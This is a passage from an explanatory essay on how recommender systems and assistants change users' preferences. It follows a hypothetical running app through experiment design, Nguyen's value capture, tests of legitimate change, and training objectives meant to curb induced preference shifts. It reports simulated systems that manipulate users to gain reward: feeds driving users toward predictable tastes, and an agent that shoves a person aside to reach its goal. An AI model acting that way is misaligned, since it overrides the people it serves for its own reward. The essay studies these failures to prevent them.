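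Researchers can also measure preferences in money. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, asked Facebook users whether they would give up the site for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum, from $5 to $100 in the US. They selected 2% of the answers to carry out, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. Users who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than users who didn't, but the median value they put on it was almost the same, at $31.04 with ads and $31.95 without. Similarly, the running app's developers could offer runners small random payments to swap a scenic route for a fast one.

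### How many runners, and which ones

By a common rule of thumb, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect that is 2.8 times its standard error. For two groups of $n$ people whose weights have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number needed to detect a difference $d$ is

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.3 takes 44 runners per group. A response of 0.05 would produce a difference of 0.03, which takes about 4,400 runners per group to detect.

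Measuring signalling takes more runners than measuring the overall response, because it means comparing one difference with another. With responses of 0.5 and 0.3, the gaps between runners who saw 0.8 and runners who saw 0.2 would be 0.3 and 0.18. To detect the difference of 0.12 between those gaps, the developers would need about 540 runners in each of four groups. They should also follow up people who delete the app. If runners who hate being told they don't care about pace are the ones who leave, the average for those who stay will be misleading.

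These calculations assume that one runner's treatment doesn't affect another's choices. But runners talk to each other, and a group who train together would soon notice that their numbers made no sense. The Apple Watch trial excluded several people who had compared step counts with friends or used other tracking apps. Assigning whole running clubs to the same display would avoid most of this, but members of a club tend to be alike, so each adds less information. If clubs have 20 members and weights within a club have a correlation of 0.05, the test needs almost twice as many people (1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95).

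Data can also leak between groups when the two algorithms being compared train on the same pool of data, so that each learns from the other's users. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) report signs of this in a large experiment that promoted recent content in some countries but not others. Among the countries without the promotion, engagement with recent content was higher in those where people's viewing had overlapped more with viewing in the promoted countries. The sleep-reminder experiment probably had some leakage too, which Luo and colleagues expect would have made its effects look smaller than they were.

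Training each algorithm only on its own users' data stops the leak but leaves both algorithms with less data, and one may suffer more from this than the other, especially if the groups differ in size. One remedy is to compare two groups of equal size and leave everyone else out of the analysis. Another is to assign clusters of similar users together, which reduces the leakage without discarding data, provided the clusters capture who learns from whom. Every design that Brennan and colleagues tested reduced the bias only partly. For a month-long test of the running app's display, the simplest solution is to stop updating the model until the test is over.

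### Keeping some people out from the start

A month is too short to show how years of seeing a pace score affect someone. To measure that, a company needs a long-term holdout group, a random set of users who never get the feature. Since 2013, Facebook has assigned some new accounts to a group that sees almost no ads, which made up 0.5% of users when Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied it. They compared people who had seen ads for years with people who had seen almost none, and found no detectable difference in how much the two groups valued Facebook, even among its longest-standing users.

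The running app could hide the pace score from 1% of new users while still recording their choices. If the gap between their choices and everyone else's widened with each year of membership, the effect would be building up. This holdout group would show only the total effect, so the developers would still need the shorter tests to find out how much of it was signalling or learning. They would also have to decide whether to withhold the suggestions based on the score as well as the score itself. If the holdout group still got those suggestions, the comparison would measure the effect of seeing the score but not the effect of the recommender.

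Hiding the score from people who already have it is easier, but it tests the effect of removing the score, which may differ from the effect of introducing it. Gauthier and colleagues found on X that switching a system off may not undo what switching it on did. If hiding the score changes nothing, the score may never have mattered, or it may have changed people's preferences years ago. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only by making a comparison with new users who never had the score.

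### False labels and leading questions

Telling a runner that their weight on pace is 0.2 when the app has estimated 0.8 is a lie, and it may do harm. In the Apple Watch trial, people who saw step counts that were too low reported worse mental health than those who saw accurate counts, and their blood pressure and heart rate rose relative to that group. The researchers call these results preliminary because they tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. A university ethics board approved the trial. Participants had agreed to be in a study, though they were given a false account of its purpose and learned the truth only at the end. People who have only accepted an app's terms of service have not agreed to anything like this.

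The delayed follow-up makes the problem worse. If the developers reveal the deception before the follow-up, they may change people's answers, and if they wait, people go on believing something false about themselves for another eight weeks.

An honest alternative is to randomise whether people see their true estimate. This measures the effect of having the display, which is often what a company most needs to know, although it can't show how the effect depends on the number shown. Another is to vary the number only within the margin of error. If the evidence is consistent with any weight from 0.7 to 0.9, the app can show some runners 0.7 and others 0.9, and say that the figure is approximate. The displayed numbers would then differ by 0.2 instead of 0.6, so the test would need nine times as many people, or about 390 per group instead of 44. For an app with a million users, that is a small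 increase, and it avoids deceiving anyone.

Asking people what they want can also change what they want, or at least what they do. In the MovieLens experiment, users watched slightly more of the films that the site had merely asked them about. A runner who has to rate the importance of pace every week may start to think about pace on every run. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided a similar problem by asking what Facebook was worth to people without mentioning ads. The running app's developers can rely on route choices instead of questions where possible, and mix questions about pace with others about weather, company and traffic. They can also question a new random sample of runners each time, so that nobody answers twice, and wait until the end to question some runners, to see whether the early questions made a difference.

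## Deciding which preference changes are acceptable

An experiment can show that a pace score made people care more about pace, but not whether that was bad for them. People get many of their tastes from others. A friend introduces them to a kind of music, or a running club turns a casual jogger into a racer. Kanwal and Tran point out that some institutions change what people want on purpose. Schools try to instil fairness and tolerance, for example, and health services try to make smokers want to quit. Anyone who thinks an algorithm shouldn't do the same has to explain what makes it different.

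Marta, a hypothetical user of the running app, used to run in the woods with her sister and thought racing was silly. Then she started seeing a pace score after every run. A year later she trains along the canal, races most weekends and says she loves it. Suppose she would never have taken up racing without the score. If a colleague had talked her into it instead, few people would think anything had gone wrong.

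The makers' profit from Marta's new hobby and the score's reach of a million people are not good objections to the app, because a paid coach would also profit and a school curriculum also reaches that many people. Hidden influence is easier to object to, but Marta could see the score all along.

### What value capture takes away

Nguyen's more specific objection is that scores like this one encourage value capture, in which people take on an outside value without adapting it. The main example is US News and World Report's ranking of American law schools. Schools used to have different missions, such as research, corporate law or social activism, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied online discussions among applicants and found that, once the rankings appeared, most simply aimed for the "best"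 school.

The schools also tried to raise their rank, but they may only have been responding to incentives, since a drop in rank meant fewer donations and applicants. Some applicants also had a practical reason to care about rank, because employers look at it. Nguyen thinks most applicants had come to value rank itself. That is plausible, but people who discuss admissions online may be unusually keen on rankings, and we can't fully separate the two motives from their posts.

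Nguyen accepts that values usually come from other people. A friend taught Nguyen to enjoy jazz, but she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, Nguyen still loved exactly what she loved about it. Her taste was a starting point for Nguyen to adapt. To explain why adapting a value matters, Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people find out whether a goal suits them by trying it and treating their interest or boredom as evidence. Nguyen began rock climbing with the usual aim of completing harder and harder climbs, and was miserable. Nguyen came to enjoy climbing only after aiming for elegant movement instead.

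A standard metric is hard to adapt in this way, because institutions need it to mean the same thing everywhere. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. That made it a good measure of what land was worth to a household, but only locals could judge it, while officials far away could work with acres. Marta's pace score also has to be comparable with a stranger's, so it leaves out her sister and the trees.

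People who adopt a metric as it stands skip the work of deciding what they value, and are likely to end up with values that fit them badly. Nguyen's argument rests on this bad fit, so consent doesn't solve the problem. Someone can freely choose a value "off the rack" and still find that it doesn't suit them. Nguyen compares the choice to a software licence, which users can accept or refuse but not edit. Nguyen argued in an earlier draft that value capture violates autonomy, but dropped this argument after reading feminist philosophers on how much anyone's autonomy depends on other people.

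### When a metric is harmless or useful

Nguyen does not object to using a number as a proxy. "Getting healthier" is too vague to guide everyday decisions, so a person may aim for a step count instead, and they remain in control if they keep checking whether doing so makes them healthier. Nguyen suspects that many cases of value capture begin this way, with people who buy a tracker to improve their health and years later have forgotten that this was the reason.

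Games are another harmless case. Players try hard to win for an evening because trying is fun, then stop caring about the score. A New Yorker review, excerpted on Penguin Random House's page for Nguyen's 2026 book *The Score*, describes this as learning "the distinction between goals and purposes". Marta may be treating her races like this, but she sees her pace score after every run, so she has less opportunity to stop caring about it.

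Value capture doesn't always change how people describe their values. An academic may sincerely say they care about truth but judge each of their articles by how often it is cited. Nguyen calls this application capture. A developer who only asked Marta what she valued about running could miss it, because she might still answer "being outdoors" while counting any slow run in the woods as a failure.

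Standard metrics also have benefits. They motivate people, make decisions easy to explain and let large groups work towards the same goal. Nguyen thinks the benefits of shared targets outweigh the harms for carbon emissions and vaccination, but sees far less to gain from a shared definition of fitness or good music. Nguyen proposes "value federalism", in which people pursue some values collectively and keep others local or personal, much as a country divides lawmaking between national and local government.

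Letting people help design a metric solves only part of the problem. In a slightly fictionalised example, Nguyen joined colleagues from across a university's humanities departments to defend the departments against cuts. Nguyen wanted the group to push for creative work too, but nobody could track creativity over the years, so the group settled on targets for staff numbers and racial diversity. The running app's users would face the same difficulty if they voted on what it should score.

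*Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from *The Score*, explains why people often don't notice that a metric involves a choice. Scales measure weight accurately, but someone had to decide that weight should stand for health. Nguyen calls it objectivity laundering when accurate measurement hides such a value judgment. In the running app, pace is a fact, but treating a faster run as a better one is a value judgment.

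The excerpt also describes how a metric can eliminate alternatives to what it rewards. Critics score wine without food, because the same wine can be superb with one dish and dull with another. High scores sell wine, so many winemakers now produce big, bold wines that do well in tastings but are less interesting with food. People who grow up with these wines may never learn what they are missing. Nguyen advises trusting large-scale measurement most for things that stay the same between contexts, can be counted mechanically and involve no value judgment. An antibiotic's ability to kill bacteria meets these conditions, but the health of a knee does not, since an Olympic sprinter may accept pain in old age for a medal, while a casual climber mainly wants to keep climbing into their sixties.

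*The Score* is less helpful on how to escape value capture. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes Nguyen's answer: "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here."

### Replies to Nguyen

An unsigned essay, *Is "Value Capture" a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, argues that Nguyen looks for reflection at the wrong moment. People think about their values when they buy a tracker, then follow its number without thinking, as someone might decide once to eat the same breakfast every day. The essay considers this acceptable if they adopt the metric willingly and check now and then that their reasons still hold.

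That is close to Nguyen's exemption for proxies, so the disagreement is about whether people do the checking. The essay concedes that many may be too lazy. Someone deciding at the time of purchase also can't take account of what they will learn by living with the number. The essay is more convincing when it questions the link between scale and harm. Nguyen shows that large institutions need standard metrics, but not that people are worse off whenever they adopt one.

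Leslie (2023), in *Seduced By The Machine*, thinks that people partly want apps to capture their values, because apps get them to do things they would otherwise put off. He compares this to a founder who hires a ruthless finance director to cut costs and discovers a year later that the director is running the company, which the founder never agreed to.

Yu Bingxia (2026), in *优绩主义者为什么不快乐？* ("Why Are Meritocrats Unhappy?"), suggests that chasing scores may be what some people want deep down. Nguyen turned to climbing as a relief from academic work and promptly began chasing difficulty grades. Yu sees blaming the score as a way to avoid responsibility for a desire. This may well be true of some people, but even someone who loves scores in general needs a particular one to chase, and the running app gave Marta pace as that score.

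The weakest part of Nguyen's argument is the empirical claim that standard values usually fit people worse than values they have adapted. Self-tracking experiments suggest that counting can spoil some activities and improve others. A standard goal may suit some people very well, and Marta could be one of them.

### Four tests of one change

To judge Marta's case, we could ask whether she agreed to the change beforehand, whether she approves of it now, whether she endorses her new desire on reflection, or whether the change came about in an acceptable way.

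When Marta joined, she accepted the terms of service and knew that the app would score her pace. She did not agree to become someone who loves racing, and would have refused if asked. But she had never raced, so her refusal would have been poorly informed. Always deferring to the earlier self would also rule out a lot of education, since few children ask in advance to like poetry. Consent is a better guide when people seek the change themselves. If Marta had turned on the score because she wished she were keener on training, she would have little reason to object when it made her keener.

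Marta is now delighted with how she has changed, and so is Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example, after a feed has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Each change also altered the standard the person uses to judge it, so they would probably approve whether or not it was good for them.

Research on adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get, gives another reason to doubt later approval. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated the idea with Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that inequality shapes people's preferences about work, care, risk and obedience. A woman whose family would punish her for taking a job may sincerely say that she prefers to stay at home, but that doesn't show that the arrangement is good for her.

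Marta's options may also have narrowed. The app may have stopped suggesting woodland routes, and her sister may have found someone else to run with. If so, Marta may be settling for racing because it is the best option left. The developers could check by restoring the woodland routes, encouraging her to run with her sister again for a few weeks, and then asking what she prefers. If she still chooses racing, her approval is stronger evidence that the change in her preferences is acceptable.

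Some adaptations are sensible, such as taking up swimming after a knee injury. Dismissing what people say about their own lives is dangerous, because it lets others overrule them. But regret is usually stronger evidence than approval. If Marta craved a high score but wished she didn't, she would be judging the change harshly despite its pull on her.

Reflective endorsement is a way to look for this kind of conflict. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. Marta's love of racing passes this test if, after thinking it over, she wants to be someone who loves racing. The test can detect a compulsion that a satisfaction survey would miss. But an app can influence second-order desires too. If it praised "serious runners" every day, Marta might come to want to be one, and then endorse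 racing for that reason. We could ask what she would endorse if she were fully informed and had all her options open, but nobody can observe that, and a company that had to guess would be tempted to guess in its own favour.

The last test is whether a preference changed through a legitimate process, regardless of the result, just as people can accept an election as legitimate without liking the winner. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change. Ammann provisionally judges legitimacy by how far people direct the process themselves, and whether they can slow it, stop it or change its course.

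Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. The first is a man who suspects he is missing something in it and listens for weeks until he loves it. The second is a woman who joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Their taste is the same, so it can't explain why only the second case seems wrong. In a third case, someone becomes obsessed with jazz through recommended videos they never looked for. Ammann thinks this case has some features of the other two.

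Marta's case is also mixed. The change in her preferences seems more acceptable if she turned on the score because she was curious about racing and could hide it whenever she liked than if an update added the score along with nightly warnings that she was about to lose her streak.

This test has gaps. People can freely reason their way into cruel values, and a test of process alone would not rule them out. The ability to stop is also not always essential. Someone who gives their phone to a friend for a month and tells them not to return it has a good reason to give up that ability. Ammann also plans to test the account against parenting and education, where children direct little of what happens to them.

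Still, this is the most practical of the four tests, because developers can apply it before anyone's preferences have changed and without guessing what users would say on reflection. It also explains part of the difference between the app and a friend. A friend who talked Marta into racing would probably notice if she was miserable and let her drop it, whereas an app may keep sending reminders. But Ammann's concern about blocking legitimate change applies to this test too. If the app had protected Marta's original tastes by suggesting only woodland routes, she might never have discovered that she liked to race.

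### Learning about oneself from a feed

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that recommenders can make it both harder and easier for people to be authentic. Brown describes authenticity mainly as acting on the desires one endorses and understanding what one is like.

Recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they learn mainly from behaviour, which doesn't show whether people are glad they watched something. Brown also cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which participants could set limits on their screen time that were hard to override. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them through the final weeks. Overall, screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Many people evidently want to scroll less than they do, and a system that learns only from their scrolling will miss this.

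Recommendations can also help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". Brown adds the invented case of Hao, a married man in his forties who knows he is bisexual but rarely thinks about it. He notices that much of his feed is for LGBTQ+ people, concludes that he behaves like one of them and decides to explore that side of himself.

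The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who rely on an algorithm to learn about their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves. Doyle's example is a person who announces that they are angry on the basis that their Amazon Halo wristband has detected anger in their voice. Brown replies that House and Hao didn't defer to an algorithm in this way, because their feeds prompted them to ask a question and they answered it themselves. Brown also thinks it is reasonable to learn from people like oneself, as when someone deciding whether to have a child asks how similar people have found parenthood.

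But people can be wrong about why they see something. Hao may live in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with many LGBTQ+ residents, and see those posts because of his location. In another invented case, Farah considers herself a progressive Muslim but sees posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and cuts down contact with her relatives. If she saw the posts only because of the part of London she lives in, she has distanced herself from her family to change behaviour that had nothing to do with the posts. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain in what way they treat users as similar.

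An explanation would have helped Farah, but it couldn't show whether House discovered an existing attraction or the recommendations helped to form it. This may matter less than it seems for deciding whether the change was acceptable, since House was free to ignore the recommendations and drew her own conclusion. Brown also recognises that the two parts of authenticity can conflict. If House had had full control over her recommendations, she would probably never have asked for sapphic music.

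### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that AI systems should be aligned with standards suited to their jobs rather than with an individual's preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. They think existing methods already do something like this. People who rate chatbot answers usually apply standards such as harmlessness rather than report what they would want as users, and a model can learn an approximation of those standards from their ratings.

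For the running app, the closest human role is a coach. A good coach may well lead a runner to love racing, but will also ask what the runner hopes to achieve, watch for injuries and avoid making the runner dependent. A map app has a narrower purpose, which doesn't include changing anyone's taste in roads. This approach can therefore explain why the same change might be acceptable from one product and wrong from another.

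The main difficulty is deciding who defines the role. Coaching has long-standing norms, but no human job closely resembles being an assistant that remembers years of someone's conversations. The company that sells the assistant would strongly influence what counts as a good one. Some roles also have unjust histories, such as the "good secretary" who never argued with the boss. The standards for a role probably change more slowly than one person's tastes, but AI systems could still change them, just as they might change what raters consider a good answer.

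### A limit on how far a system may move people

Kanwal and Tran call their approach Constructive Alignment. A system may try to improve people's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | In Marta's case |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system limits conflict between a person's wants, goals, identity and values | Racing should not keep clashing with her commitment to run with her sister |
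| Reflective endorsement | The person does not seriously regret how things went | She should still be glad about the change at the end of the year |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences stay within a set distance of a baseline | Her interest in pace should not rise too far above what it would have been without the app |
| Epistemic integrity | The system does not worsen factual errors that affect what the person wants | The app should not lead her to believe that faster runs are always healthier |
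| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open | The app should go on suggesting woodland routes |

They express the bound on influence as

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \qquad\quad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B \qquad\quad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ is the system's policy and $\pi_0$ is the baseline policy. The function $d$ measures the distance between the preferences expected under each policy, $B$ is a budget for the whole period and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap at each step.

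In the earlier numerical example, the runner's weight on pace would have stayed at 0.4 without the display. With the display, it was 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 over the first four months, so the gaps are 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35. With a cap of 0.25, the app would break the rule in the third month. With a total budget of 0.6, it would break it in the fourth, when the gaps add up to 0.85.

The formulas don't quite do what Kanwal and Tran intend. They describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline, so it treats a jump of 0.2 in one day like a drift of 0.2 over a year. The budget counts the same gap again at every step, so even a small permanent change eventually exhausts it. The distance compares expected preferences, so a system equally likely to raise or lower someone's preference by the same large amount would appear to have no influence. Developers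 could fix all three problems with different formulas.

The choice of baseline is a deeper problem. Kanwal and Tran let it depend on the product, so an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction. The bound measures how much people change but not whether they are better off, so helping a smoker quit would use up the budget just as encouraging a habit would.

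Some of the other criteria would miss the problem that worries Nguyen. People whose values a metric has captured can be wholehearted and energetic, because their values have become simpler. If Marta stopped caring about her sister and the woods, her inner conflict would disappear. She would also endorse the change by Kanwal and Tran's standard, which uses the preferences a person has at the end. Of the five criteria, the bound on influence would be most likely to detect a problem.

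Kanwal and Tran present the criteria as one possible set and leave the limits for others to choose. Until someone can justify a particular number, developers would do better to investigate a change that exceeds the bound than to judge it by the bound alone. They might well find that Marta's love of racing is fine, especially if she chose to see the score and can turn it off. But if the app has stopped suggesting the woods, it should start again, even if she says she doesn't miss them.

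## Choosing a training objective when preferences can change

Every training objective scores a system's actions by someone's preferences. If the system can change those preferences, its developers have to decide which version of them to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide, using their DR-MDP, a model in which a system's actions can change how a person judges those actions.

### Eight objectives

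In the table, $R_\theta$ is the score that a person with preferences $\theta$ gives to a step. The person has preferences $\theta_0$ at the start, $\theta_t$ at step $t$ and $\theta_H$ at the end. The policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ always does nothing.

| Objective | What training looks for | Reason to choose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Highest $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | Whoever lives through a step should judge it | Rewards turning people into someone who gives higher scores |
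| Final reward | Highest $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores any objections from before the change |
| Initial reward | Highest $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | Gives no credit for changing how people score | Holds people to old wishes, even if they hate the result |
| Natural-shifts reward | Highest $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta$ | Allows for changes that would happen anyway | Gives no credit for helping people improve on that course |
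| Constrained real-time reward | Highest $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ among policies that leave preferences as inaction would | Rules out influence | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Highest $R_{\theta_t}$ for the current step | The system can't plan to change anyone | Ignores later harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | Highest $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}$ | Uses the preferences that someone has judged best | Someone has to choose $\theta^*$ |
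| ParetoUD | An efficient policy with $EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$ for every $\theta$ | No version of the person would rather have had no system | Often permits little except inaction |

In the last row, $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score of policy $\pi$ under preferences $\theta$. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if it scores at least as high as inaction under every set of preferences the person could reach. ParetoUD picks one of these policies that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other scores higher under one set of preferences without scoring lower under another. ParetoUD compares the system with inaction separately under each set of preferences, so developers don't have to assume that scores under different preferences are on the same scale.

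### The poet under different objectives

Derek, the man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life, shows how much the choice matters. In a simplified version with invented numbers, each step of a poet's life is worth 10 to Derek while he is ambitious and −10 once he is unhappy. Each step of his ordinary life is worth 0 either way. Encouragement makes him an unhappy poet from the next step on, and if it stops he gives up poetry and becomes ambitious again. Over four steps, the totals are:

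| What the assistant does | Real-time reward | Final reward | Initial reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourages him at every step | −30 | −30 | 30 |
| Encourages him for three steps, then stops | −30 | 30 | 30 |

Under real-time reward, the assistant leaves Derek alone because as a poet he would hate every step. Under initial reward, it encourages him because the ambitious Derek counts the same three steps as successes. Under final reward, it pushes him into poetry and stops just in time for him to regain his ambition and look back fondly on a life he hated. Carroll and colleagues' version of the example gives the same best policies.

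Natural-shifts reward does no better than initial reward here. Derek stays ambitious if the assistant does nothing, so this objective scores every outcome by his ambitious preferences. Myopic reward doesn't protect him either, because it doesn't count unhappiness that begins at the next step. Privileged reward gives whichever answer the developers build in. Only real-time reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave him alone.

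That looks like the right answer for Derek, but the cautious objectives leave almost everyone alone. Under ParetoUD, the AI trainer never nudges Diana off the couch, because the tired Diana objects. Any preferences a person could come to have get a veto, however odd they are. If a feed could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, the preferences he would then have could block the feed from teaching him to check sources, even if he never became one.

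ParetoUD can also allow influence that many people would reject. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie rates this at least as highly as inaction, so ParetoUD allows it. But the score he gives his situation at the time falls from −1 to −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target. Carroll and colleagues class this result as hard to assess.

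An objective that counts only some versions of a person can sacrifice the others, and one that protects every version lets any of them block a change. As Bob's and Diana's cases showed, no formula based on payoffs alone can find the right balance. But these toy problems were built to show that each objective can fail, not how often it would fail in a real product. A flawed objective may work well enough in a narrow product whose developers know what kinds of influence are possible.

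### Penalising induced changes

Developers can also combine objectives. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a simulated feed on the sum of three:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \Big[\hat r(u_t, x_t) + \nu_1\, \hat r(u_0, x_t) + \nu_2\, \hat r(u_t^{\text{rnd}}, x_t)\Big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user picks at step $t$, and $\hat r$ is its value to someone with the given preferences. The first term uses the user's current preferences and the second uses their initial ones. The third uses the preferences they would have had by then if the feed had chosen items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. A feed loses points if it leads users to pick things they would otherwise have disliked.

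Nobody can observe these preferences directly, so the method begins by training a neural network on records of what earlier feeds offered and what users picked. The network estimates each user's preferences at the next step, and an assumed rule converts those estimates into the probability that the user will choose each item. Developers can then simulate how users would respond to a feed before releasing it.

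The researchers tested this on simulated users who chose more predictably when they had certain preferences, which gave the feed a reason to push them that way. The table shows the average value of what users picked, with $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ both set to 1:

| Feed's training | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
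| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with all three terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The feed trained for long-term engagement drew users towards a single set of preferences, and what they then chose was worthless by their original preferences. Adding the other terms to the training objective raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05, but this mostly shows that the training worked, because it aimed at that score. Engagement fell by about 30%, a loss that the researchers call slight but few companies would.

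These figures come from training with full access to the simulated users. When the researchers trained the feeds on the learned user model instead, the penalised feed still did far better, with a combined score of 15.52 compared with 3.36. But the user model estimated the unpenalised feed's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, so it ranked the feeds correctly but badly understated how harmful the unpenalised one was. Real users would be harder to model, and the network also needs records from a varied set of past feeds. The random feed is also a questionable baseline, because in the simulation it moved users' preferences in the opposite direction from the engagement-trained feeds.

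The added terms also leave some incentive to change people. In the earlier running-app example, a month of tiresome messages about pace lowered the rating by one point and then raised every later monthly rating by 0.4. The two extra terms also count the original runner's annoyance, so the loss rises to 3 points. The gain is still 0.4 a month, because the original runner values the suggestions the same as before. The total gain therefore exceeds the loss in the eighth month instead of the third, and training over a year would still favour the messages.

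### Ignoring effects that pass through preferences

A path-specific objective removes this remaining incentive by rewarding an action only for effects that don't pass through the person's preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call preferences a "delicate" part of the world, because it is hard to specify what they should be and easy to do harm by manipulating them. The system chooses the action $a$ that gives the highest value of

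$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

where $U$ is the total reward, $\bar a$ is some default action, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the person's preferences would have developed after the default. The running app would score its suggestions by the original weight of 0.4 on pace, whatever the messages did to the runner. The messages would cost a point and earn nothing.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate path-specific objectives with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective scores its plans as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.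 An app trained this way would have no incentive to turn a runner into a racer, but it could serve a runner who took up racing independently.

To estimate how preferences would change by default, developers can simulate a policy they trust, apply a rule for how preferences usually drift, or assume preferences stay as they are now. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. Each slowed the drift in readers' interests without meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw.

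A path-specific objective is therefore safe only if a system's side effects on preferences are mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability, and proving that it holds is an open problem. The running app doesn't meet this condition even when it only fits and displays its estimate, because the display alone doubled the runner's interest in pace. Derek isn't safe either, because by default he would have remained ambitious and wanted the assistant to push him. Over more than one step, developers also can't identify the effect that the objective needs from experiments alone, so they have to simulate it or make further assumptions.

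### Giving old data less weight

Other researchers treat changing preferences mainly as a problem of stale data. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Their training penalty counts older comparisons less:

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\, \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that the model gives to a judge's choice, $t_i$ is when the judge made it, $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With monthly data and $\gamma = 0.9$, a comparison from the most recent month counts in full, and one from a year earlier counts 28% as much.

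When preferences drifted, this method clearly beat methods that ignored dates, and when they didn't, it matched the ordinary version. The researchers created the drift artificially, for example by labelling part of the data with one reward model and the rest with another. But *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that some real people's preferences also changed over repeated sessions. For these participants, models trained on earlier answers got worse over time in three out of four settings.

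A system can also update continually. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on its own conversations with a user. The model reached a win rate of over 85% after 50 interactions and unlearned its old behaviour when the user's preference changed.

### Why tracking a change does not reveal its cause

All of these methods move a system closer to what people want now, regardless of why they want it. Son and colleagues attribute drift to "external factors", so their model doesn't account for drift that a chatbot causes. In the running app's first four months, the runner's weight on pace was 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75. The plain average is 0.61. If each month counts half as much as the next, the average is 0.69, which is closer to the current weight but further from the 0.4 that the runner would have had without the app. The method would give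 the same result for a runner whose interest in pace had grown for reasons unrelated to the app.

Tomašev and colleagues give a more general version of the problem. In their full model, social norms drift at a steady speed $v$, and users adjust to them at rate $w$. The assistant learns at rate $\lambda$ and pulls the user towards its estimate with strength $\alpha$. In the long run, for a single user,

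$$\text{assistant's error} = \frac{v}{\lambda} \qquad\qquad \text{user's lag behind the norms} = \frac{(\alpha+\lambda)\,v}{\lambda\, w}$$

The assistant's error doesn't depend on $\alpha$, the strength of its pull on the user. With the researchers' default settings ($v = 0.002$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$), the error stays at 0.02, but the user's lag rises from 0.04 when $\alpha$ is 0 to 0.20 when $\alpha$ is 0.4. Developers who monitored only the error would rate these two assistants as equally good, even though the user's lag is five times as large with the second.

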